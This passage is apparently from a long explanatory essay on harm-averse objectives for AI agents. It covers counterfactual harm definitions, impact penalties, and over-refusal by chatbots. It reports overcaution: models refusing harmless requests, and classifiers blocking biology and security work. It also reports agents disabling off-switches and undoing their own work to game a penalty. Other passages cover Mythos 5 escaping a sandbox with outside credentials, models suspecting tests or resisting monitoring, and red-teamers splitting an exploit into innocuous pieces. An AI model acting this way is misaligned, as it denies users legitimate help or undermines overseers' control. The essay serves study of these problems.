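U already counts the loss once, so the agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm. It prefers the gentle treatment whenever λ is above zero. The risky cure's advantage over no treatment is 0.3 − 0.1λ, so if it is the only treatment available, the agent stops offering it once λ exceeds 3. The agent then lets 30 more patients in every hundred die to avoid killing 10.

No ordinary clinical trial can measure h, because no patient can be observed both with and without the drug. The harm of 10 in a hundred depends on the assumption that allergic patients are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. The risky cure harms nobody if all of them would have died without it, and 20 in a hundred if all of them would have recovered. The trial's survival rates would be the same in both cases.

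Richens and colleagues build a general argument on this gap. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as nearly all objectives in machine learning do. They call it strictly harmful if maximising it can lead to choosing one action when another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in the environment makes it strictly harmful, provided that the default action and two other actions overlap in the utilities they can produce. The change used in the proof alters what would have happened otherwise but not the outcome statistics of each action. The factual objective therefore ranks the actions as before, even though a different action is now less harmful.

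Harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful if λ is above zero. The comparison favours it, however, because the theorem assumes that the agent knows the true causal model of its environment. An agent that learns only from statistics can't tell which of two causal models is true if both produce the same statistics, whatever its objective. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that needing a causal model is a limitation, and discuss calculating upper bounds on harm when the model is unknown.

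### Harm aversion is not risk aversion

An investment example shows how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. Alice invests $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies Alice's investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant maximises expected return minus λ times the variance. When λ is just below 0.003125, it multiplies the investment by about 1.6, and when λ is just above that value, it cancels the investment. It doesn't make the clever trade at any λ. The trade adds no risk, but the objective still penalises it for the variance of Alice's original investment, as though the assistant had caused the market's ups and downs.

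A harm-averse assistant compares each action with leaving the investment alone. The trade can only make Alice better off, so its harm is zero. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because the investment would often have returned more than $80. This assistant never cancels. It makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9 and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

The example shows that variance is a poor measure of the damage an agent does, but it is less reassuring about harm aversion. At λ = 10, which sounds cautious, the assistant still multiplies Alice's stake by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. She might reasonably want an assistant that takes both kinds of loss into account.

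Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to randomised trial data that predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. They measure harm against a dose of zero. The best dose is 19.3 mg a day if λ is 0, and 17.3 mg if λ is 100. Near the maximum improvement, small gains bring large increases in harm. Accepting 0.2 per cent less improvement halves the expected harm, and accepting 2 per cent less reduces it by 90 per cent.

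This trade-off is very favourable, but the harm was tiny to begin with. With the paper's published parameters, the expected improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and the expected harm is about 0.005 points, which is why λ has to be so large to move the dose by 2 mg. The only outcome is symptom severity, so the restlessness that aripiprazole can cause doesn't count as harm. The study demonstrates the method, but advising anyone on a dose would take a much fuller model.

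### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. By its definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than the default, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The definition doesn't require that the person would in fact have been better off under the alternative. The test for causation lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine a different action.

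In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise implies that the heart attack did him no harm. But if we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues can get the same answer by ignoring some of the causal routes from an action to its outcome, but Beckers and colleagues object that there is no principled guide to which routes to ignore.

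Whether an action harms someone or only fails to benefit them depends on the default level of utility. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, he hasn't harmed Robin, because Robin had no reason to expect them. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, the default is higher and Batman has harmed him. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where nobody expects one.

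*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the amount of harm as the lower of the default and the alternative's utility, minus the actual utility. If several alternatives qualify, the largest result counts. When the default is that the patient recovers, the gentle treatment harms 16 patients in a hundred, those whom the risky cure would have saved. The risky cure harms 20, including everyone it kills, because it kills them before the disease can, as the heart attack did with Batman.

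Both definitions favour the gentle treatment, but they differ sharply about doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that, if the default is no treatment, a hospital doesn't harm anyone by refusing to treat all its patients. By their own method, it would harm 46 in every 100. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and depends on the question. Someone asking whether a drug is harmful normally wants to compare it with a placebo, and a drug isn't harmful to some patients just because another would work better for them.

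They also offer counterexamples. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries a rescue, and another will fire if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him. By the rival definition, the officer harmed him, which seems wrong. In another case, Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The default must be high enough for the robbery to count as harm, but then Alice has also harmed Bob, just by keeping her own clubs.

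These are good objections to the definition as a general account of harm, but they matter less to a designer than the choice of default, which can reverse a decision under either approach. Suppose medication keeps a patient at half of full health, while surgery would cure him but has a 1 per cent chance of killing him. If the default is full health, the medication does 0.5 units of harm and the surgery does 0.01 on average. But if he has taken the medication for years and half health has become his default, the medication does no harm and the surgery does 0.005 on average. An agent that minimises harm would then choose the medication, however small the risk of surgery.

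Beckers and colleagues count this in favour of their approach, because it avoids gambling when a good enough result is certain. Under their approach, though, a patient can also lose the chance of a cure by getting used to being ill. Harm-penalised utility with the medication as the default would be less extreme, because U still includes the value of the cure. The agent would choose surgery whenever λ was below 98.

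The default can also be hard to apply consistently. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. They take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. But the five patients are currently alive. If that is their default, leaving Billy alone harms all five under the definition, because it lets them fall below the default when another action would have saved them. The conclusion that nobody is harmed holds only if the patients' default is to die of their illnesses. Most people would agree that the hospital must not kill Billy, but that judgement is unlikely to come from the default.

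The choice of alternatives also matters. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car avoids a worse crash by hitting a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or carrying on, and can argue that the harm was justified. Bob adds a third option, in which the car alerts him so that he can steer, and claims that he would then have escaped unhurt. The paper's definition makes their disagreement precise but does not settle it. Neither Beckers and colleagues nor Richens and colleagues give a general method for choosing a default.

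### Penalising change instead of harm

Some researchers have tried to avoid defining harm by penalising large changes of any kind. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. Nobody thought to forbid that in particular, but a general penalty on side effects might prevent it. Such penalties have the form

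score = reward for the task − λ × impact

and differ mainly in how they measure impact.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compared the world in which someone switches on an AI with the world in which it stays off. One suggestion was to describe each world by a very long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise differences between the lists. The facts need to be coarse, because even a harmless action moves some air molecules. They hoped that an AI with a dangerous goal would still leave most of the world alone.

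Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It measures impact by the situations that an agent puts out of reach. If a robot breaks a vase, no sequence of later actions will bring back a room with that vase intact, whereas if it moves a chair, it can move it back. The reachability of a state is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all:

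impact = average over all states of max(0, reachability under the baseline − reachability now)

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, compares what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. After each possible action, it estimates how well the agent could do on a set of auxiliary goals, and compares this with how well it could do after a moment of inaction:

impact = average over auxiliary goals of |attainable value after acting − attainable value after doing nothing|

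Turner's published version also rescales this quantity. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as impact too, which is deliberate, because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. The thesis reports that even randomly generated auxiliary goals make an agent more careful, although they contain no information about what people want. Spilling paint in a factory, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

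Suppose a factory robot earns 5 points for taking the direct route across the floor, which spills paint, and 4 for going round. The spill changes its attainable values by 2 on average, and the detour changes them by only 0.1, because it only affects where the robot ends up. If the penalty is λ times the change, the robot scores 5 − 2λ for the direct route, 4 − 0.1λ for the detour and 0 for standing still. It spills the paint if λ is below about 0.53, goes round if λ is between that and 40, and stands still if λ is higher. These numbers are invented, and the range in which the robot goes round could be far narrower.

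Researchers tested these methods between 2018 and 2020 in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation took a longer path that left the box movable. The agent using attainable utility preservation also left its off-switch working, while penalties that counted only losses did not prevent the agent from disabling it.

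SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced in 2019, is a harder test. Its worlds are larger and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to its neighbours, so one move can destroy a pattern far away. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns, and the test measures how much the agent disturbs the others. Turner and colleagues found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many side effects. According to the thesis, the method added little overhead and did not reduce task performance. These results are encouraging, but in both settings the researchers knew which changes to avoid and could check for them.

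### The side effects of impact penalties

In another of Krakovna's gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state of the world, the agent takes the plate off the belt, because eating the sushi would be an irreversible change. On a larger scale, an agent with this baseline would have reason to stop people from cutting down trees, moving house or growing up. It is penalised for all change, including change it didn't cause, much as using the state on arrival as the baseline makes the doctor responsible for every death from the disease.

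Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted avoids this, because the person eats the sushi in both. But it can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues used to test for this, the agent earns a reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The agent then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, so that the world matches the one in which it never acted. A medical agent with the same baseline could cure a patient and then have a reason to make sure he died when he would have died without treatment, because the penalty would otherwise count everything he did with the rest of his life.

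Krakovna's group and Turner both adopted a baseline that compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back in danger. This baseline can also remove the reason to clean up. If a robot opens a window and the wind will later blow a vase off the sill, people want the robot to close the window. But once the window is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to close it. The penalty can prevent the damage only if it includes the predicted breakage when the robot opens the window.

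A capable agent may also find ways around the measure. In 2020, Armstrong described an agent that builds a second agent to do its work. The second agent can change the world a great deal while keeping the first agent's abilities close to the baseline. The penalty then stays near zero because it measures only what the first agent could do, even though the people nearby may have lost most of their options.

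*Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) made the aim clearer by rewarding an agent for remaining able to do tasks that people might give it later. The reward counted only tasks that would still have been possible under a baseline policy, so the agent had no reason to save the sushi. Turner's thesis describes the problem as a game in which a person tells the AI its true objective only after it has begun to act. Until then, the AI does best by keeping its options open for a range of plausible objectives. This explains why side effects are worth avoiding, which a bare dislike of change doesn't, but somebody has to say which objectives are plausible. If none of those objectives includes friendship, the AI has no reason to preserve anyone's friendships.

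A high λ, the weight on the impact penalty, remains a problem for all these methods because useful work has an impact. Curing a disease changes far more than a small harm such as kicking a credit card under a fridge, so a penalty that applies equally to good and bad changes discourages the cure more strongly. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested starting with a very high λ and lowering it until the AI does something useful. That could work if the first useful action is safe, but a dangerous plan with a large enough reward might appear first.

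Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Turner's robot can stop in the middle of a factory floor, but a car on a motorway has to keep steering. If each action is compared with leaving the car unsteered, staying in the lane counts as a large impact because it prevents a crash, and a high enough λ makes crashing score better.

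## Language models trained against harmful output

Developers have trained many chatbots to avoid harmful output and have measured some of the drawbacks, so chatbots are a real example of a strong penalty on harm. Unlike a car on a motorway, a chatbot can nearly always safely do nothing, because it can refuse to answer. If a developer measures harm against inaction, a refusal counts as zero harm, even though the person asking may go without a bug fix or advice about a medicine. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal.

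### How harmlessness training works

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace the usual aim to a 2021 proposal that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A language model begins by learning to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices. The usual assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

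1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that people choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The assistant then answers many requests, and an algorithm adjusts it to maximise

average r − β × distance from the original model

The distance reflects how much the probabilities of the assistant's answers have changed. A large β keeps the assistant close to where it started, which limits the optimisation pressure on the reward model.

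The reward model's scores depend on what people compared. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In one, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful one. Many early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever users expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The assistant could score well on a provocative request just by recognising it and declining, which is much easier to learn than giving good help.

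Suppose a model gains h points for a useful answer to a harmless request, loses c points for a harmful answer, and gets zero for a refusal. If a fraction p of similar-looking requests are harmful and the model can't tell which, refusing them all is better than answering them all when pc is greater than (1 − p)h. If h is 1 and 2 per cent of the requests are harmful, refusal is better once c exceeds 49. But if the training data on sensitive topics give no credit for usefulness, h is zero, and refusal is better however rare the harmful requests are.

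Developers can also replace many of the human comparisons with written rules, called a constitution. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) describe one version of this method in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. A model trained only to be helpful receives a request such as how to steal a grandfather's wallet, and starts to explain. Another model criticises that answer against the constitution and rewrites it as a refusal with reasons. The developers then train the assistant on the original request paired with the rewritten answer. Half of the paper's training examples were made this way, and the other half taught helpfulness.

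Bai's group introduced this approach in late 2022, partly to get an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading the question. Optimising too hard remained a danger, and overtrained versions scolded users or added the same reassuring phrases to answer after answer.

### The first tests of over-refusal

Bai and colleagues' 2022 experiments gave early evidence of a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at picking the more harmless of two answers, and one trained only on harmlessness did worse than chance at picking the more helpful. A reward model trained on both learned both distinctions reasonably well, so the tension came partly from training on only one kind of preference.

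*XSTest*, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, tests whether a model refuses requests that only sound dangerous. It contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, wholly or partly refused about three fifths of the safe prompts. GPT-4 refused fewer than a tenth of them and still turned down nearly all the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attributed much of the problem to models reacting to single words like "kill" rather than to the meaning of the request.

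Justin Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024), by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded risky. It has 80,000 of these prompts, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. On a subset of about a thousand hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus refused around nine in ten and GPT-4o fewer than one in ten. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. Other language models judged which prompts were harmless, so some of the labels are debatable. The hard subset consists of prompts that leading models had tended to refuse, so its scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often ordinary users are refused.

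### What the newest models refuse

In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, developers now publish how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it responds harmlessly to harmful ones. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 per cent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.05 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of harmful requests.

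The table below shows how often models from 2026 responded to a harmful request without assisting the harm. The percentages come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The first column is for the model alone, and the second is for the claude.ai website, where the model has standing instructions on how to behave. The last column summarises what Anthropic's system card for each model reports about over-refusal. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share a card, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 each have their own.

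| Model | Harmless responses, model alone | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered there | very low |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | very low |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | higher than Sonnet 4.6 on security coding |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | among the lowest of recent models |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | low |

These figures aren't comparable with the 99.78 per cent for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic keeps changing its test prompts. The instructions on the website reduce the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 assists with from 5.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

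Fable 5.1 has the lowest score in the first column, but some of its failures are arguably good answers. Most of its gap with Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to inject more safely. A doctor who compares that answer with what the user would otherwise have injected might count it as preventing harm. Many of its flagged answers discouraged drug use. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative.

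Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes a similar pattern. The model rarely over-refused, and its rate of harmless responses was slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of its responses about illegal drugs. The trade-off was clearer when Opus 5.5 acted as a coding agent. Of the models compared, it assisted most often with harmless security tasks and with dual-use ones, which could serve either attack or defence, but it also refused malicious tasks least often. Sonnet 5 had changed in the opposite direction, refusing malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refusing more harmless ones.

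OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was also more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI's evaluations check separately whether a model avoided unsafe output and whether it "complied with a benign request". Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran all these tests itself. It built its main safety test from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores on that test don't describe average use.

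### Biology and security work

People working in biology or computer security get many more refusals than these rates suggest, because Anthropic measured over-refusal in Fable 5.1 without the additional safeguards it uses in production. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a conversation and can block it even when the model would have answered.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. It also refused about 35 per cent of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The system sometimes flagged a science question as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through the task. So a user often gets a weaker model's answer rather than nothing, which makes the loss smaller but harder to notice.

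Anthropic has since narrowed these blocks. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine. Its classifiers interrupt defensive coding less often than Fable 5's did, but still more often than Opus 5's. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's, and attributes this partly to Opus 5 being less capable at cyberattacks, which allows looser safeguards.

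Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the next version, released in November. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks provided little or no protection.

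### The cost to reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *Safety Tax*, a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, tested this on a model trained to reason at length before answering. Training it on examples of immediate refusal cut its rate of harmful answers from about 60 per cent to under 1 per cent, but lowered its average accuracy on mathematics and science problems by about 31 per cent. Training on examples that included reasoning about safety before the response lowered accuracy by only about 7 per cent, but left the rate of harmful answers at about 31 per cent.

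The training examples probably contributed much to the large loss, because each one taught the model to stop reasoning after a sentence, and hard mathematics problems need more. The experiment also applied safety training separately, after the model had learned to reason, whereas developers can mix safety and reasoning training. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that training for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but not those of large ones. *Safety Tax* is good evidence that a crude method can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability, but weak evidence about how much ability the largest companies' models lose through safety training.

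### Grading the answer instead of the refusal

In August 2025, OpenAI changed what it rewarded. Its older training sorted requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. This works badly for dual-use questions, such as how much current it takes to ignite a firework, because a full answer helps a saboteur and a refusal fails a display technician. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described grading the content of the answer, whatever the request. The reward is, in essence,

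helpfulness × safety

Multiplying helpfulness by safety removes the advantage that subtracting a penalty for harm can give to a bare refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partial answer to the firework question scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Its reward is 0.45, while a bare refusal gets 0 because it helps nobody. If the reward were instead helpfulness minus λ times harm, with harm at 0.1 and λ at 6, the partial answer would score −0.1 and lose to the refusal. But under multiplication, a complete answer with a safety score of 0.5 would earn 0.5 and beat the partial one, so the method depends on graders giving very low safety scores to seriously dangerous content. OpenAI also counts a reasoned refusal that suggests safe alternatives as somewhat helpful, so declining can still earn a reward.

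Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two methods in released models and in a controlled experiment. They report that the new method made models more helpful and safer (especially on dual-use requests), and made the remaining unsafe answers less severe. The controlled experiment is better evidence because the released models differ in many other ways.

Anthropic made its change in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which treats failing to help as a real loss, even when declining is the right choice. It warns against citing unlikely harms, adding needless caveats, lecturing, and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. It also suggests imagining that a thousand different people sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. Under the constitution, Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer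 to do harm, and should grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

Claude's constitution includes a short list of prohibitions, such as one on helping with weapons of mass destruction, that work as constraints rather than penalties. They limit what Claude itself may do and don't require it to prevent such things everywhere. Claude can therefore always comply with all of them at once by refusing, but the constitution adds that refusing may still conflict with Claude's other values.

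The low over-refusal rates in Anthropic's 2026 system cards are consistent with this aim, but they don't isolate the constitution's effect. Rates were already well below 1 per cent before January 2026, and each new model also differs in its data and abilities. The refusals that Vals AI recorded came after the constitution. Even if the constitution makes the model more willing to help, it can't stop a separate classifier from blocking the conversation.

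### Is the trade-off inherent?

Huang and colleagues argue in *Position* that developers can improve helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that which takes priority should depend on context. An expert may need frank technical detail, while a vulnerable user may need more protection. The history of over-refusal gives this view a good deal of support. GPT-4 did much better than Llama 2 on the safe prompts in *XSTest* while still refusing most of the unsafe ones, and OpenAI claims gains in both helpfulness and harmlessness for safe completions and for Astra. Many early refusals happened because models misunderstood the prompt.

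The case for a lasting trade-off starts from requests whose meaning is clear but which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A penetration tester and a criminal hacker can type the same words. Huang and colleagues themselves describe a model that refuses to write a post promoting military aggression, after which the user asks for one encouraging a strong national defence. The second request would be harmless if the user had not just made the first.

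Anthropic hired testers from Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. They spent about 74 hours sending more than 6,500 requests but never got a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. To prevent those exploits by refusing, Fable 5.1 would have had to refuse requests that ordinary programmers make every day.

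Both views fit a simple model. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score. Scores for harmless requests follow the standard normal distribution. Scores for harmful requests have the same spread but a higher mean, which is 3 for a mediocre classifier and 5 for a good one. The developer blocks every request that scores above some threshold.

| Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked, mediocre classifier | Harmless requests blocked, good classifier |
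|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.8% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 2.8% |

Replacing the mediocre classifier with the good one is a large Pareto improvement. With either classifier, though, blocking more harmful requests means blocking more harmless ones, and this trade-off is steepest for the last fraction of harmful requests. If one request in ten thousand is harmful, the good classifier, which blocks only 0.4 per cent of harmless requests, still blocks about 38 of them for each harmful one it catches.

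An improvement on both sides therefore shows that the older system was wasteful, but the newer one may still face the trade-off. Further gains may have to come from information that isn't in the request. Vetting programmes supply some of it by checking who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a vetted biologist and an anonymous user can get different answers to the same question. OpenAI similarly makes Astra more cautious with accounts it has flagged as potentially high risk. However, a student or an independent researcher may find it hard to qualify for vetted access.

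### When one failure could be catastrophic

Some over-refusal may be worth accepting even if it frustrates nearly everyone it affects. Suppose that one biology request in a million comes from someone trying to start a pandemic, that the model's answer raises their chance of success by one in a thousand, and that a pandemic would kill ten million people. Answering these requests then causes an average of one death per hundred answers, and few answers to biology questions are worth that. The argument doesn't depend on giving harm special priority, because it holds even if a life lost counts exactly as much as a life saved.

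The conclusion depends heavily on how much the answer helps the attacker. If it raises their chance of success by only one in a million, the expected harm is one death per hundred thousand answers, and those answers might well save more than one life by speeding up work on vaccines or treatments. The invented figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and real estimates could easily differ by as much. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and gives it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

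Caution is also easier to defend while a developer is still learning how its safeguards fail. Anthropic says it has temporarily accepted a wider margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks for Opus 5.5 while it works on reducing false alarms. A developer can later lift an unnecessary block, but it can't take back an answer that has helped start an epidemic. This reasoning supports strict limits on a few subjects, but not refusing a question about a Python process. It is weaker if an attacker can find the same help elsewhere, because the block then prevents less harm while hindering honest users just as much.

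### What refusals reveal about stronger optimisers

Over-refusal confirms part of the earlier mathematics. Bai and colleagues' training algorithm searched for answers that scored well on harmlessness, and when the objective rewarded helpfulness too little, it found answers that said almost nothing. But the chatbot is the result of that search and doesn't necessarily search in the same way itself. When it declines a request, it isn't necessarily comparing possible futures and choosing the one with the least harm.

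Russell and Norvig's machine is dangerous because it acts on the world to stop suffering, whereas an over-cautious chatbot declines to act. Tests like *XSTest* grade one reply at a time and give the model no opportunity to protect people by taking away their freedom. Over-refusal rates therefore can't show whether a more powerful agent would respect that freedom.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, explain why success in one kind of test may not carry over to the other. Some researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably does what its developers want on tasks they can check. Others focus on what a very capable system would try to achieve, and whether it would take control. Jha and colleagues argue that the two aims can conflict, because making a system more competent at its tasks may also make it better at evading oversight.

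Anthropic's own results show that a model can refuse harmful requests and still ignore limits that keep it from finishing a task. Mythos 5 has the highest score for the model alone in the table of harmful requests. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to confine a program, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The lower rate is encouraging, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

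Reducing one kind of harm can increase another. Del Pinal and colleagues trained models on three constitutions, which described a virtuous agent with its own projects and sense of worth, a subordinate agent that defers to humans, and a generic helpful and harmless assistant. The virtuous models did especially well at avoiding ordinary harms such as helping with crimes. But more training made them more inclined towards behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as resisting monitoring or seeking resources. The subordinate models were the least inclined towards such behaviour but the easiest for malicious users to misuse. All the models were far weaker than the systems that worry Del Pinal and colleagues, so the experiment shows a tendency but doesn't predict how those systems would behave.

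Developers have been able to reduce over-refusal because users notice it and complain. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 is partly a response to customers' feedback about safeguards. A chatbot that refuses too much doesn't stop its developer from retraining it, and people notice the loss while it is still small enough to correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of revising the objective at intervals also requires an agent that changes the world slowly and lets people change its objective. We can't tell from a refusal rate whether a stronger optimiser would do either.

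## Objectives that limit how hard harm is pushed down

People may be slow to correct a bad objective, or unable to, so researchers have also looked for objectives that would do less damage if left uncorrected. Impact penalties try to do this by discouraging change of every kind. The designs below let an agent change things but limit how much it will give up for a small reduction in harm.

### Stopping at enough

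In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. Applied to harm, the idea becomes a limit on how much harm is allowed. A care service with this rule might have to raise the elderly man's safety to 5 units and then do its best for his other goods. He would end up with 5 units of everything, the best life his budget allows. With a safety target of 8, he would get only 3.5 units of each of the others. Somebody therefore has to choose the target well, and the service still needs a full list of his other goods.

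A ceiling also works less well when the agent is unsure how much harm an option will do. Suppose the playground council sets a ceiling of 5. It knows that a locked gate does no harm, but its estimates for the other options have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the council wants to be 95 per cent sure of staying below the ceiling, it can build B, which has an estimated harm of 3 and provides 8 units of goods. To be 99 per cent sure, it has to build C, which provides 5 units. At 99.999 per cent, only the locked gate qualifies. An agent that maximises its chance of staying below the ceiling will therefore lock the gate. The council can prevent this by setting a required level of confidence, but it then has to choose that level as well as the ceiling.

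*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests ceilings on language models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. To find a threshold, the researchers had a reward model score answers for harmlessness, from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so up to one in ten answers above that threshold were still harmful by its judgement.

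SITAlign builds an answer piece by piece, maximising helpfulness while keeping the expected harmlessness score above a threshold. At each step it calculates a new penalty weight, which is zero when the expected score exceeds the threshold, so the method then maximises helpfulness alone. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, SITAlign did 22.3 per cent better on helpfulness than a method that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, but it did worse on harmlessness. Raising the threshold made answers less helpful and, beyond a certain point, hardly any more harmless. This supports reducing harm only until it is low enough, but the SITAlign paper leaves open whether a threshold still protects people when the search exploits errors in the score.

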